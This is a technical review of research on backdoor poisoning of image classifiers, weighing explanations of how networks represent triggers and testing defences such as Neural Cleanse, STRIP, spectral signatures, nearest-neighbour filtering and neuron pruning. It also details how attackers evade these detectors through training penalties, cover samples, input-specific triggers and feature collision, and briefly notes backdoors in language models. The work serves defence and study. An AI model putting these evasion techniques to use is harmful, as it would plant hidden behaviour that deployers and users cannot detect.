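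*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier analysis of loss curves, which found that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, mainly in early training. Some defences therefore flag samples with an unusually low early loss as suspicious. The faster learning fits the shortcut explanation, but it doesn't rule out dominance. Thousands of copies of one pattern, all with the same label, push the weights in the same direction, which would make the trigger's signal both quick to learn and strong.

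Early learning is also less reliable when poison is rare. Guo and colleagues tested two defences of this family on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training set poisoned. PIPD flagged 90% of TaCT's poisoned samples but also 59% of the clean ones. ConfusLearn, which first adds randomly labelled images to make the clean ones harder to learn, flagged all of TaCT's poisoned samples and no clean ones. This suggests that the network still learned the poisoned samples differently. But against the adaptive version of Blend from the last section, ConfusLearn flagged 79% of the poisoned images and 59% of the clean ones.

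Liu and colleagues' own experiment bears more directly on what happens to the frog. They estimated the mutual information between an image X and its feature vector T,

I(X;T),

which is the amount that knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. In an ordinary network this quantity is of little use. Different images practically always get different vectors, so its true value depends only on the number of images. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with random noise added to the activations, so that fine differences between vectors no longer count as information.

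Liu and colleagues first tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a BadNets attack on 10% of the images. In every class, the mutual information between the input and its features, I(X;T), rose early in training and then fell as the network discarded details. It stayed higher in the target class than in the clean classes throughout, and the poisoned samples accounted for the whole difference. They conclude that the features of a poisoned sample encode both the trigger and the original content. This counts against a pure shortcut, in which the features would record only the trigger's presence. The trigger is the same square in every poisoned image, so such features would carry very little information about the image.

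The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the poisoned samples came from all ten classes. They were therefore more varied than photographs of any single class, so there was more information for their features to preserve. The original class alone can contribute up to 3.3 bits. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the original class from the features of triggered inputs, and compare its accuracy with that on the same images without the trigger.

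Liu and colleagues also compared six attacks using a stealth measure based on these information curves. BadNets was consistently among the stealthiest, even though its trigger is easy to see. Yet it had the clearest separation in Qi and colleagues' silhouette scores. The two measures evidently capture different things, and a clustering defence depends on the distances that the silhouette score measures.

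On balance, the evidence favours a mixture in which the network quickly learns a trigger detector and adds the detector's output to features that still describe the original image. Tang and colleagues' plots in the last section fit this too, since poisoned images from two source classes moved closer together but overlapped only partly.

### An example that can be solved exactly

Seddik and Seddik show how such a mixture can arise. Their data are the three clouds from the first section (clean source, clean target and poisoned samples), and the classifier is a single artificial neuron,

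f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which assigns x to the source class if f is positive and to the target class if it is negative. The first term is an ordinary linear score. The second takes one feature of the input, u·x, squares it and gives it the weight β/2. Least squares fits w, β and c to the labels +1 and −1. The attacker poisons a fraction π of the source class, which is half of the data, so the poisoning rate as defined earlier is π/2.

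The inputs may have thousands of dimensions, but only three of them affect the result. After rescaling the data so that each cloud has variance 1 in every direction, Seddik and Seddik split the problem into

- the feature u·x
- the part of the difference between the classes (the signal) that the feature doesn't capture
- the part of the trigger that lies along neither of the other two.

The fitted neuron gives no weight to any other direction. This reduces clean accuracy and ASR to integrals over one variable.

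In the simplest case, a hidden trigger is at right angles to the signal and the feature points along the trigger, so the third coordinate drops out. The clean source class is centred on (0, S), the clean target class on (0, −S) and the poisoned samples on (A, S). Here S is half the distance between the classes and A is the trigger's displacement, both in standard deviations. The poisoned samples therefore keep the whole source signal and are a distance A from both clean classes along the feature.

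Without poison, least squares sets β to zero. Poison makes β negative, by an amount that grows with πA² while the poison is rare. A triggered input has a feature value of about A, and squaring it gives A², so the total push towards the target class grows with πA⁴. When poison is rare and the trigger strong, the ASR is approximately

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · q/(4 + q)), with q = πA⁴,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

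At S = 1.5, for example, clean accuracy is 93%. The source signal contributes about 0.69 to the score of a typical triggered input, and the squared feature can contribute anything down to −1.69. The ASR passes 50% when the squared feature's contribution reaches −0.69. The squared feature works like a shortcut, since it responds to the trigger and ignores the signal, but it still has to outweigh the signal, as the dominance explanation requires. Even an arbitrarily strong trigger gives an ASR of only 98.5%, because some source inputs have too much source signal to overcome.

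The attack barely affects clean accuracy. To first order in π, one class gains exactly as much accuracy as the other loses.

Removing the squared term leaves a linear classifier, whose ASR follows the same formula with e/(2 + e) in place of q/(4 + q), where e = πA². As π shrinks, the necessary trigger strength therefore grows as π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier but only as π^(−1/4) with the squared feature. With S = 1.5 and 1% of the source class poisoned, a 50% ASR requires a displacement of about 4 standard deviations with the squared feature and about 12 without it. With 0.01% poisoned, the displacements are about 13 and 118.

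Seddik and Seddik offer this mechanism to explain reports that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training set. Their formula gives a weaker result, since the trigger still has to be about 1.8 times as strong if the dataset grows tenfold and the number of poisoned samples stays fixed.

### Alignment, and how far the model reaches

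The attack is efficient only if the feature u points at least partly along the trigger. If u is perpendicular to the trigger, β is zero and the neuron is just a linear classifier. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the trigger, so a network with frozen random features gains almost nothing. When Seddik and Seddik also trained u, it reached 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. For their main results, they set u equal to the trigger direction, which is a fair approximation for weak triggers and a rougher one for strong triggers.

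The trigger may also align with the signal. If it points partly towards the target class, a classifier trained only on clean data will respond to it too. With S = 1.5, A = 4 and a cosine of −0.5 between the trigger and the source signal, the attack success rate is 69% even with no poisoned training data. Seddik and Seddik don't count this as a backdoor.

The direction matters in another way. The displacement in standard deviations is A = αT, where α is the trigger's size in the original units and

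T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

with v the trigger's direction and Σ the covariance within each cloud. Suppose v lies along one of the cloud's axes. If the clean data have variance 4 along it, T is 1/2, and if they have variance 1/4, T is 2. An attacker therefore needs a trigger only a quarter as large in the second case. The paper's prose states the opposite, that triggers along high-variance directions are cheaper, but this contradicts its own definition of T.

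Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on pairs of image classes, such as ships and birds from CIFAR-10, but they drew their training and test points from Gaussian clouds fitted to those classes. The theory assumes data of this kind, so its close match with experiment confirms the algebra but is not a fully independent test. For ships and birds, with 1% of the source class poisoned and α = 3, they report an ASR of 97% with feature learning and 28% without. Clean accuracy also differs, at 72% and 66%, although the theory predicts that it should be the same, so some of the gap in ASR may come from one classifier being better than the other. They also trained neural networks with frozen and with learned features, and found that the networks with learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate.

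The theory explains why a trigger detector is cheap to learn, but not where a deep network puts the poisoned samples.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, by Manoj and Blum (2021), examines which classifiers can learn a detector in the first place. They define memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of sets of inputs, irrelevant to the clean data, that a family of classifiers can memorise while still classifying the clean data correctly. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for sets of patched images, and that none can succeed if it is zero. If the capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with a different patch.

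In the two-dimensional picture, if clean inputs vary only along the x-axis, the classifiers x + 2y and x − 5y give the same answers on all of them. An attacker can therefore use the weight on y for the trigger without affecting clean accuracy. If clean inputs also varied along y in ways that mattered for their labels, changing that weight would reduce clean accuracy.

This is a condition for a backdoor to exist, and it doesn't imply that the features will separate. A network could in principle use its spare capacity to give patched frogs exactly the same features as airplanes. Large networks probably have spare capacity, so the zero-capacity case offers little protection in practice.

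### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

These explanations apply whether or not an attacker planted the pattern. Training would treat a white square the same way if it just happened to appear in many airplane photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue from this in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack.

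Their first example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. The altered photographs are plausible and their labels are correct, so it is hard to say what a detector should flag. Their second example uses a network trained on unaltered ImageNet. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can push this network towards answering "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

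So a small, distinct cluster within a class shows only that the class contains an unusual subgroup, which might be patched frogs or seaplanes. To decide which, a defender can add an assumption, such as latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues list others from existing defences: that the trigger is small, that poisoned samples don't help the network classify clean ones, or that enough clean images support every important natural feature. Each assumption suggests a way to evade the defences that rely on it. Clean-label attacks, for example, can violate the second, because their poisoned airplanes really are airplanes and so can help the network classify clean ones.

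Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the model's average output on an example with the feature (measured, for instance, by how far the labelled class leads the others), when the training data include exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more,

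s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the modified dataset. They prove that a detection method based on the assumption works when the assumption holds, and report that an efficient approximation works against a variety of standard attacks.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify assuming that the planted feature is the strongest by linking strength to the attack's success. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is reasonable if the defender wants to remove whatever gives outsiders the most control over the network, but less convincing if the aim is to find tampering. They note that adding a picture of a rare dog breed rapidly improves accuracy on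 that breed. This makes the breed a strong feature by their definition, but deleting its pictures would harm the network and leave the poison in place.

There is also a gap between strength and success. An attacker cares about the total effect of n poisoned samples, and that is the sum of the individual strengths:

g(n) − g(0) = s(0) + s(1) + … + s(n − 1).

An attack that needs 1,000 samples to reach a given total effect has a tenth of the average strength of one that needs only 100. The assumption therefore fits efficient attacks such as BadNets best. An attacker who can poison more samples could spread the same effect across them, perhaps making the backdoor weaker on average than some natural feature. Adding triggered images with correct labels, as Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks do, should also lower the average, because those images have the feature but work against the backdoor.

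### Source-specific backdoors

TaCT also uses cover samples, which are images that have the trigger but keep their correct labels. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the attacker put the trigger on images of cars and relabelled them as airplanes, then added cover samples. The rule "trigger means airplane" gives wrong answers on the cover samples, so the network has to combine the trigger with evidence that the image shows a car.

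The dominance and shortcut explanations both predict that TaCT will weaken the separation, so it doesn't help decide between them. A shortcut that ignores the image no longer fits the training data, and the trigger must not dominate the cover samples. If the trigger added the same vector to every image's features, that vector would have to move cars into the airplane region while leaving trucks in the truck region. A long displacement towards the airplanes would probably move the trucks too, so the network needs a more limited displacement or one that depends on the image.

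The measured effect varies. Guo and colleagues trained an EfficientNetV2 with 0.3% poisoned samples and 0.3% cover samples, and the attack success rate was 86.4%. They tested Beatrix and CCAUD, two detectors that rely on poisoned and clean samples having separate features. Neither beat chance at any threshold, even though they chose the thresholds knowing which samples were poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' smaller network, however, SCAn and SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's poisoned samples.

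It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the backdoor being source-specific and how much from the cover samples. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the adaptive attacks work on every source class, and their poisoned samples separate even less from clean ones than TaCT's do. This suggests that weak separation doesn't require a source-specific backdoor. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cover samples, though, because the adaptive attacks also use weaker triggers during training than at test time.

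### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who trains the network can remove most of the separation by adding a loss penalty that grows with the difference between clean and triggered features. Tan and Shokri did this with a white square on 5% of the training images, then ran two defences, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. The table shows the poison that Spectral Signatures failed to remove, and the ASR of networks retrained on the data left after each defence. For Activation Clustering, they assumed that the defender discards the cluster with the higher share of poison.

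| Network and dataset | Training | Poison left by Spectral Signatures (%) | ASR after Spectral Signatures (%) | ASR after Activation Clustering (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | with penalty | 63 | 97.3 | 76.4 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | ordinary | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | with penalty | 68 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
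| VGG, CIFAR-10 | with penalty | 47 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| VGG, GTSRB | ordinary | 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| VGG, GTSRB | with penalty | 54 | 90.3 | 74.3 |

Spectral Signatures did about as well as random deletion on CIFAR-10 and worse on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, poisoned samples made up 31% of the images with the target label, and the defence removed 1.5 times that share. Deleting the same number of images at random would leave about 53% of the poison. On GTSRB, random deletion would leave about 31%. The defence must have removed mainly clean images there, probably because the penalty had left the poisoned features nearer the centre of the class.

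Xia and colleagues applied a penalty at three depths in the network at once. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 90.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 99.2%. The F1 scores of three detectors dropped from between 0.9 and 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7. A detector that flags every input scores 0.67 in tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, so little useful detection remained.

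Penalising only the last of the three depths was much less effective. Poisoned and clean features became similar there, but at the first depth Activation Clustering still reached an F1 of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and Spectral Signatures reached 0.99. Tan and Shokri's penalty also acts on a single layer, so a defender who looked at earlier layers might have detected their backdoors too.

In theory, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows.

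An attacker who supplies only the data has a harder task. Xia and colleagues tried to design a trigger that changed the label of images in a clean network while keeping their features close to those of the target class. They then trained a new network normally on data poisoned with this trigger. The new network didn't keep the features close, because training found other weights that fitted the poisoned labels more easily and hid the trigger less well. Xia and colleagues call the attempt preliminary and still expect that poisoned data alone can reduce the difference in features.

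## Does a trigger that differs for every input have its own kind of representation?

A trigger that varies from image to image is hard to find in the pixels, but every version may still produce much the same shift in the network's feature space. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the poisoned samples of two attacks with input-specific triggers separated from clean samples almost as clearly as those of BadNets.

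The term "instance-level" can also describe a different kind of attack, which aims to make the network misclassify one particular test image. The attacker adds training samples whose features lie close to that image's, without changing the image itself. These attacks have no trigger, so there are no triggered inputs whose features could form a cluster.

### Three attacks that change each image differently

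Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a classifier together with a second network, g, which draws a trigger for each image. To make the triggers differ, they added the loss

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

which is large when two different images x and x′ get similar triggers. They also wanted each trigger to work only on its own image. About 10% of the time, training gave an image its own trigger and the target label. Another 10% of the time, it gave the image a trigger made for a different image and kept the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.3% and clean accuracy was 94.7%. With a borrowed trigger, the network still classified 88.2% of images correctly.

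This attack requires control over training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, which requires only poisoned data. It uses steganography, the hiding of messages inside other content. An encoder network hides a short text string in each image as faint noise that depends on the image, and a decoder trained alongside it learns to read the string back. The attacker relabels the encoded images, and the victim trains a classifier in the ordinary way on a dataset that includes them. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on 200 classes from ImageNet and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities. Poisoning 2% was enough for an ASR above 95% on both.

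*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends every poisoned image with the same smooth distortion, built from a 4 × 4 grid of random shifts, without adding anything to the image. Nguyen and Tran poisoned about 10% of the training images and gave another 20% a randomly altered version of the distortion with the correct label. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.6%. When 40 people tried to tell altered traffic signs from genuine ones, they were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

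Whether a trigger counts as input-specific depends on how one describes it. WaNet applies the same distortion to every image, but the resulting pixel changes differ. The pixel changes in BadNets also differ, because the same white square brightens a dark corner more than a pale one. Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if any two images get different triggers. That definition concerns only the input, so an attack can satisfy it whatever happens in feature space.

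### Why Neural Cleanse and STRIP miss these triggers

Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, set out its search. The defender looks for a mask m, which says how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern p to write there, so that an image x becomes

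(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The procedure has three steps.

1. Pick a label, such as "airplane".
2. Find a single pair (m, p) that makes the network give this label to a whole set of clean images, with a penalty on the size of the mask.
3. Repeat for every label and check whether one mask is much smaller than the rest. An anomaly index above 2 marks the network as backdoored.

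In the running example, a few white pixels in the corner are enough to make the network predict "airplane", while producing any other label takes a mask that overwrites much of the image.

The second step fails against Input-Aware Dynamic because the search needs one pattern that works on every image, and a trigger made for one image rarely works on another. The mask for the target class is therefore no smaller than usual, so the third step does not flag it. When Nguyen and Tran left out the training on borrowed triggers, the anomaly index rose to 9.43.

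WaNet avoids detection for a different reason. A single distortion works on every image, but Neural Cleanse searches only for a mask and pattern, which cannot express that distortion. When Nguyen and Tran trained without the randomly altered distortions, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. The pattern it found was a scatter of isolated points, which suggests that the network had learned pixel-level side effects of the distortion that a patch could imitate.

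ISSBA's case is less clear. Li and colleagues say Neural Cleanse fails because the trigger is different for every sample. The ImageNet results support this, since a trigger made for another image worked only 23.3% of the time. On the celebrity photographs, however, it worked 98.1% of the time, so a defender could have copied one trigger onto nearly any face. Li and colleagues don't describe the face network as an exception to their result. The size of the trigger may matter more here, because the hidden string alters the whole image and Neural Cleanse penalises large masks.

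Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, searches for a trigger using one clean image instead of a set. It averages the network's output over 40 noisy copies of that image and searches for a limited change that raises the probability of a given class. In principle, this could recover a trigger that works on only one image. But the method then identifies the target class by checking whether the recovered change also works on other images, a test that a non-reusable trigger would fail. Their study covers only patch triggers.

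Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check inputs one at a time while the network is in use. They blend each incoming image with N clean ones and look at the network's predictions for the blends. A clean frog mixed with a truck or a ship usually leaves the network unsure. A frog with a white square still comes out as "airplane", because the square survives the mixing. If y_ni is the probability of class i for blend n, the score is

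H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_ni log₂ y_ni,

and a low score marks the input as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, with 100 blends per image and a threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. It did worst with a small square on handwritten digits, where 1.85% of triggered images got through at the same setting.

This formula measures how uncertain the individual predictions are, not whether they agree. If the network is certain that one blend is a frog and the next is a truck, H is zero, just as it is when the network is certain that both are airplanes. Li and colleagues describe STRIP as using the entropy of the average prediction instead, which would be 1 bit for the frog and the truck and zero for the two airplanes. The difference may be small in practice, since the network is confident about few blends of two photographs.

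Blending disables the trigger in the newer attacks. Mixing in another picture changes the content that an Input-Aware trigger has to match and adds pixels that don't follow WaNet's distortion. In both cases, the triggered inputs had entropies in the same range as clean ones. Gao and colleagues had limited their claims to triggers that work on any input.

The tests on these three attacks date from 2020 and 2021, so they say little about current defences.

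### From varied pixels to varied features

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern in the pixels, and STRIP checks the output after changing them. An attack can evade both and still shift the features of every triggered input in the same way, so we need other evidence to tell whether it does.

Nguyen and Tran trained one network without borrowed triggers but kept the loss that makes triggers differ, so each image still had its own pattern. When they put one image's trigger on another, accuracy was only about 10%. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images are airplanes, the target class, so the network was probably classifying nearly every image as an airplane, which would mean that the different patterns were interchangeable.

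Li and colleagues also encoded their string into images of random noise, and the network gave almost all of them the target label. These images contained no object for the trigger to combine with, so the network must have been able to respond to the hidden signal alone. They don't report how often the network gives the same label to random noise without the string, which would be a helpful comparison.

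The classifier head also limits how different the displacements can be. To change the classification of a frog image to airplane, a displacement has to raise the airplane score relative to the frog score by more than the initial gap. All successful displacements of frogs therefore point partly the same way, but they can still differ a lot. Even in the two-dimensional picture, the two successful displacements were at right angles. With 512 features, each image could in principle have a displacement that is mostly different from those of other images.

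Real networks don't seem to use much of this freedom. The best evidence comes from Qi and colleagues' tests of Spectral Signatures, a defence that uses a single direction. It caught well over half of the poison for both Input-Aware Dynamic and ISSBA, whereas deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 4%. Many of the poisoned samples must therefore have stood out along one shared direction, even though their patterns differed. The silhouette scores are weaker evidence, because poison scattered in many directions far from the clean samples would raise them too.

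If a trigger works on only one image, the network has to check whether the pattern fits the picture. That check might involve many units and depend on the image in complicated ways, but its result is a yes or no, and the later layers need only carry that result. The features could therefore vary a lot from image to image in the middle of the network and still shift in one common direction at the end.

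A robustness test by Nguyen and Tran fits this account. They blurred CIFAR-10 images until the network could barely recognise the objects. Clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 35.2%, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. In a variant of the attack that moves each class to the next one, so that the target label depends on the object, the success rate fell along with clean accuracy to about 35%. The first result isn't conclusive, because a network that labels most blurred images as airplanes would also produce it.

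Qi and colleagues' measurements may not apply to the original Input-Aware attack. They studied attackers who can only poison data, whereas Nguyen and Tran trained the classifier and the trigger generator together. Joint training could arrange features differently, particularly if it includes many correctly labelled images carrying triggers made for other images. Such images act like the cover samples in TaCT.

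For WaNet, the available evidence suggests the opposite. Nguyen and Tran took 5,000 clean and 1,172 poisoned CIFAR-10 samples and projected their features onto the direction of greatest variance, as Spectral Signatures does. The two groups overlapped completely. This result is harder to dismiss than a failure with 150 poisoned samples, because almost a fifth of the samples were poisoned. A shared shift of four standard deviations would have added about 2.5 times the ordinary variance along its direction, which should usually make it stand out. A smaller shift could still have been present in another direction, and Nguyen and Tran don't report a test with whitened features.

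Li and colleagues also report that ISSBA defeats Spectral Signatures, because clean samples got unexpectedly high outlier scores. But their poisoning rate makes this result hard to interpret. They poisoned 10% of 100,000 ImageNet photographs, so about 10,000 poisoned samples had the target label. The target class had only 500 images of its own, which means about 95% of the samples with that label were poisoned. If they computed the scores from all of these samples, the clean ones would be the outliers, and their high scores would suggest that the two groups are separate.

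A defender who suspects input-specific triggers should therefore examine features rather than try to reconstruct a pattern. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) does this with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features are active together, and considers ISSBA among other attacks. In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues still listed input-aware and sample-specific triggers among those that defeat many classical defences. This is right for tools that reconstruct a reusable trigger, but in Qi and colleagues' tests SPECTRE removed almost all the poison from both Input-Aware Dynamic and ISSBA.

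### Poisoning aimed at one image

Suppose an attacker wants the network to label one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog, and can't alter that photograph. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, do this with a method known as feature collision. They take a photograph b of a frog and look for an image p that still resembles b but has almost the same features as the airplane t:

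p = argmin_x ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the image's features towards the airplane's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, with β setting the balance. Anyone who checks the image sees a frog and labels it "frog". A network that learns to classify p as a frog must then extend its frog region to a point right beside the airplane in feature space, and that region will probably include the airplane as well.

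This attack works very well when the victim keeps a pre-trained feature extractor fixed and trains only the classifier head. Shafahi and colleagues added a single poisoned image to 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the attack for 1,099 test images and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. The attacker's task was easy because the head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost any set of labels.

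A clustering defence has little to detect here, because a single poisoned sample adds only about d²/900 to the variance of a class of 900, where d is its distance from the class centre. The sample would have to lie about 30 standard deviations from the centre to double the variance in that direction. The network also has no general rule to learn, since the attacker only needs to change the boundary around one point. Other airplanes keep their labels unless they lie close to that point.

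When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, the early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features returned to those of the other frogs, while the boundary hardly moved. The airplane doesn't necessarily move with the poisoned frog, which makes the attack harder. They therefore used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the airplane into each, which raised the success rate to as much as 60%. A defender who inspects this network after training may find nothing unusual about the poisoned frogs, because their features are back among those of their class.

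Feature collision also depends on knowing the feature extractor, since two images that coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the airplane with several poisoned samples. A linear head that labels all of these samples "frog" must also label every point between them "frog", so the airplane no longer has to coincide with any one sample.

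### Comparing a sample's label with its neighbours'

Both attacks place the features of a correctly labelled frog image among those of airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, look for this mismatch. For every training image, they find the k images with the closest feature vectors. If the image's own label isn't the most common one among them, they remove the image before the final training. The features come from a network already trained on clean data, so training on the poison hasn't yet moved its features back among those of its labelled class.

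The choice of k matters because a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours may also be poisoned. With five poisoned frogs around an airplane and k = 3, all three neighbours of a poisoned frog could be other poisoned frogs, and the defence would miss it. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned samples, they can't form a majority of the neighbours. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class.

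They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with poison that caused the intended mistake without a defence. Against feature collision, with k = 5,000, it removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against the convex polytope attack, with k = 50 and about 500 images for the final training, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. It prevented the mistake every time in both tests. A simpler rule, which removes the images farthest from their class centre, caught 509 of the 510 convex polytope images but only 395 of the 800 from feature collision. The feature collision images evidently weren't always the farthest from their class centre, although their neighbours had a different label.

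The loss of clean data can be substantial when the training set is small. The 4.3% is about 21 clean images for every five poisoned ones. The method also needs enough genuine airplanes to outvote the poisoned frogs. In Peri and colleagues' experiment, the airplane's counterpart was the class of the attacked image. When they reduced that class to less than 70% of the size of the others, the defence became less reliable. Duplicating the class's images until all classes were the same size made the defence almost perfect again.

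*Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a later attack of this kind, found that poisoned samples mostly pass the test when they outnumber the images in the attacked image's true class. The defence is also less effective if that image belongs to no class in the training set, because the poison then has no group of correctly labelled neighbours around it. Stopping the attack completely required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean.

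An ordinary backdoor could defeat the neighbour test in another way if the defender takes the features from the poisoned network. In those features, 150 patched images of frogs and trucks, all labelled "airplane", may lie close together. A clustering defence can use such a tight group to detect poison, but with k = 50, each image's neighbours could all be other patched images with the same label, so the neighbour test would keep them.

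## Is the backdoor carried by a few neurons or by one direction in feature space?

In some convolutional networks, a defender can disable a simple backdoor by deleting neurons that clean images hardly activate. In vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, a single direction in feature space usually controls the backdoor, but researchers found that direction using the trigger. The two accounts overlap, because a backdoor carried by one neuron also lies along a direction, that neuron's axis.

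The difference matters to a defender because a layer with 512 neurons has only 512 axes to check but infinitely many directions.

### Deleting neurons that clean inputs don't use

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) later found similar neurons in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser, and based a defence on them.

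1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete these neurons one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Measure clean accuracy after each deletion, and stop when it falls below a chosen level.

A "neuron" here is a whole channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image. The defender first deletes neurons that no input activates, which changes nothing. The defender then deletes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls. Finally, the defender reaches neurons the network needs for clean inputs, and accuracy drops.

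Pruning worked to different degrees on the three networks. When clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for sunglasses that made the face recogniser identify the wearer as one particular person, and from 77% to 13% for a noise pattern that made the speech recogniser classify each digit as the next one. For a Post-it note on traffic signs, it had dropped only from 98% to 35%. The traffic-sign attack had no fixed target, so the 35% means that accuracy was still about a third lower on signs with the note than on clean signs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg call all three pruned networks immune, which seems too strong for the traffic signs.

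The attacks kept working until between 68% and 82% of the neurons had been deleted, and then failed abruptly. This doesn't show how many neurons carried the backdoor. The backdoor may have depended entirely on a small group of neurons deleted near the end of the sequence. A larger group with some redundancy would give the same curve, because the attack would keep working until too few of its neurons were left.

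Average activation can also be a poor guide to which neurons respond to a small patch. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) compared three ways to summarise a channel's activation map, the grid of its outputs across the image. On a grid of 16 positions, for example, a channel that outputs 1 everywhere has an ℓ1 norm (the sum) of 16, an ℓ2 norm (the root of the sum of squares) of 4 and an ℓ∞ norm (the largest entry) of 1. For a trigger channel that outputs 8 at one position and 0 elsewhere, all three norms are 8. The trigger channel therefore looks half as active as the other by the ℓ1 norm but eight times as active by the ℓ∞ norm.

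Cheng and colleagues found that backdoors distort the ℓ∞ norm most. They propose pruning on that basis and report that it lowers the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. The example suggests that this pruning should work better against small patches than against Blend, whose pattern covers the whole image.

An attacker who controls training can avoid putting the backdoor in neurons that are idle on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built an attack that evaded pruning by using the same neurons for clean inputs and the trigger. Their defence, fine-pruning, prunes the network and then trains it briefly on clean data. In some cases this reduced the ASR to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But the extra training can change weights throughout the network, so fine-pruning's success isn't evidence that a few neurons carried the backdoor.

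### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for neurons that can force the network to give one answer, whether or not those neurons are idle on clean inputs. It runs a clean image through the network, then varies one neuron in a layer while holding the others at their values for that image. In the paper's example, raising a neuron from its clean-image value of 20 to 70 lifts the target label's output from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the classification.

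Liu, Lee and colleagues picture the target class's score as a surface over the values of two neurons. In a clean network, the score is high only on a hill, where both neurons have suitable values. In the backdoored network, it is also high along a ridge where the first neuron's value is near 70, regardless of the second neuron's value. Varying the first neuron's value crosses this ridge from any starting point, so ABS needs only one clean image per class.

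Neurons that detect ordinary features can also raise a class's score. To filter them out, ABS finds the smallest increase a neuron produces for each class across images of other classes. It then ranks neurons by the gap between their best class and their second best. A neuron that detects wings might raise the scores for both airplane and bird, and so rank low. For each remaining suspect, ABS searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the required value. It reports a backdoor only if adding this pattern to clean images makes the network classify them as the suspected target.

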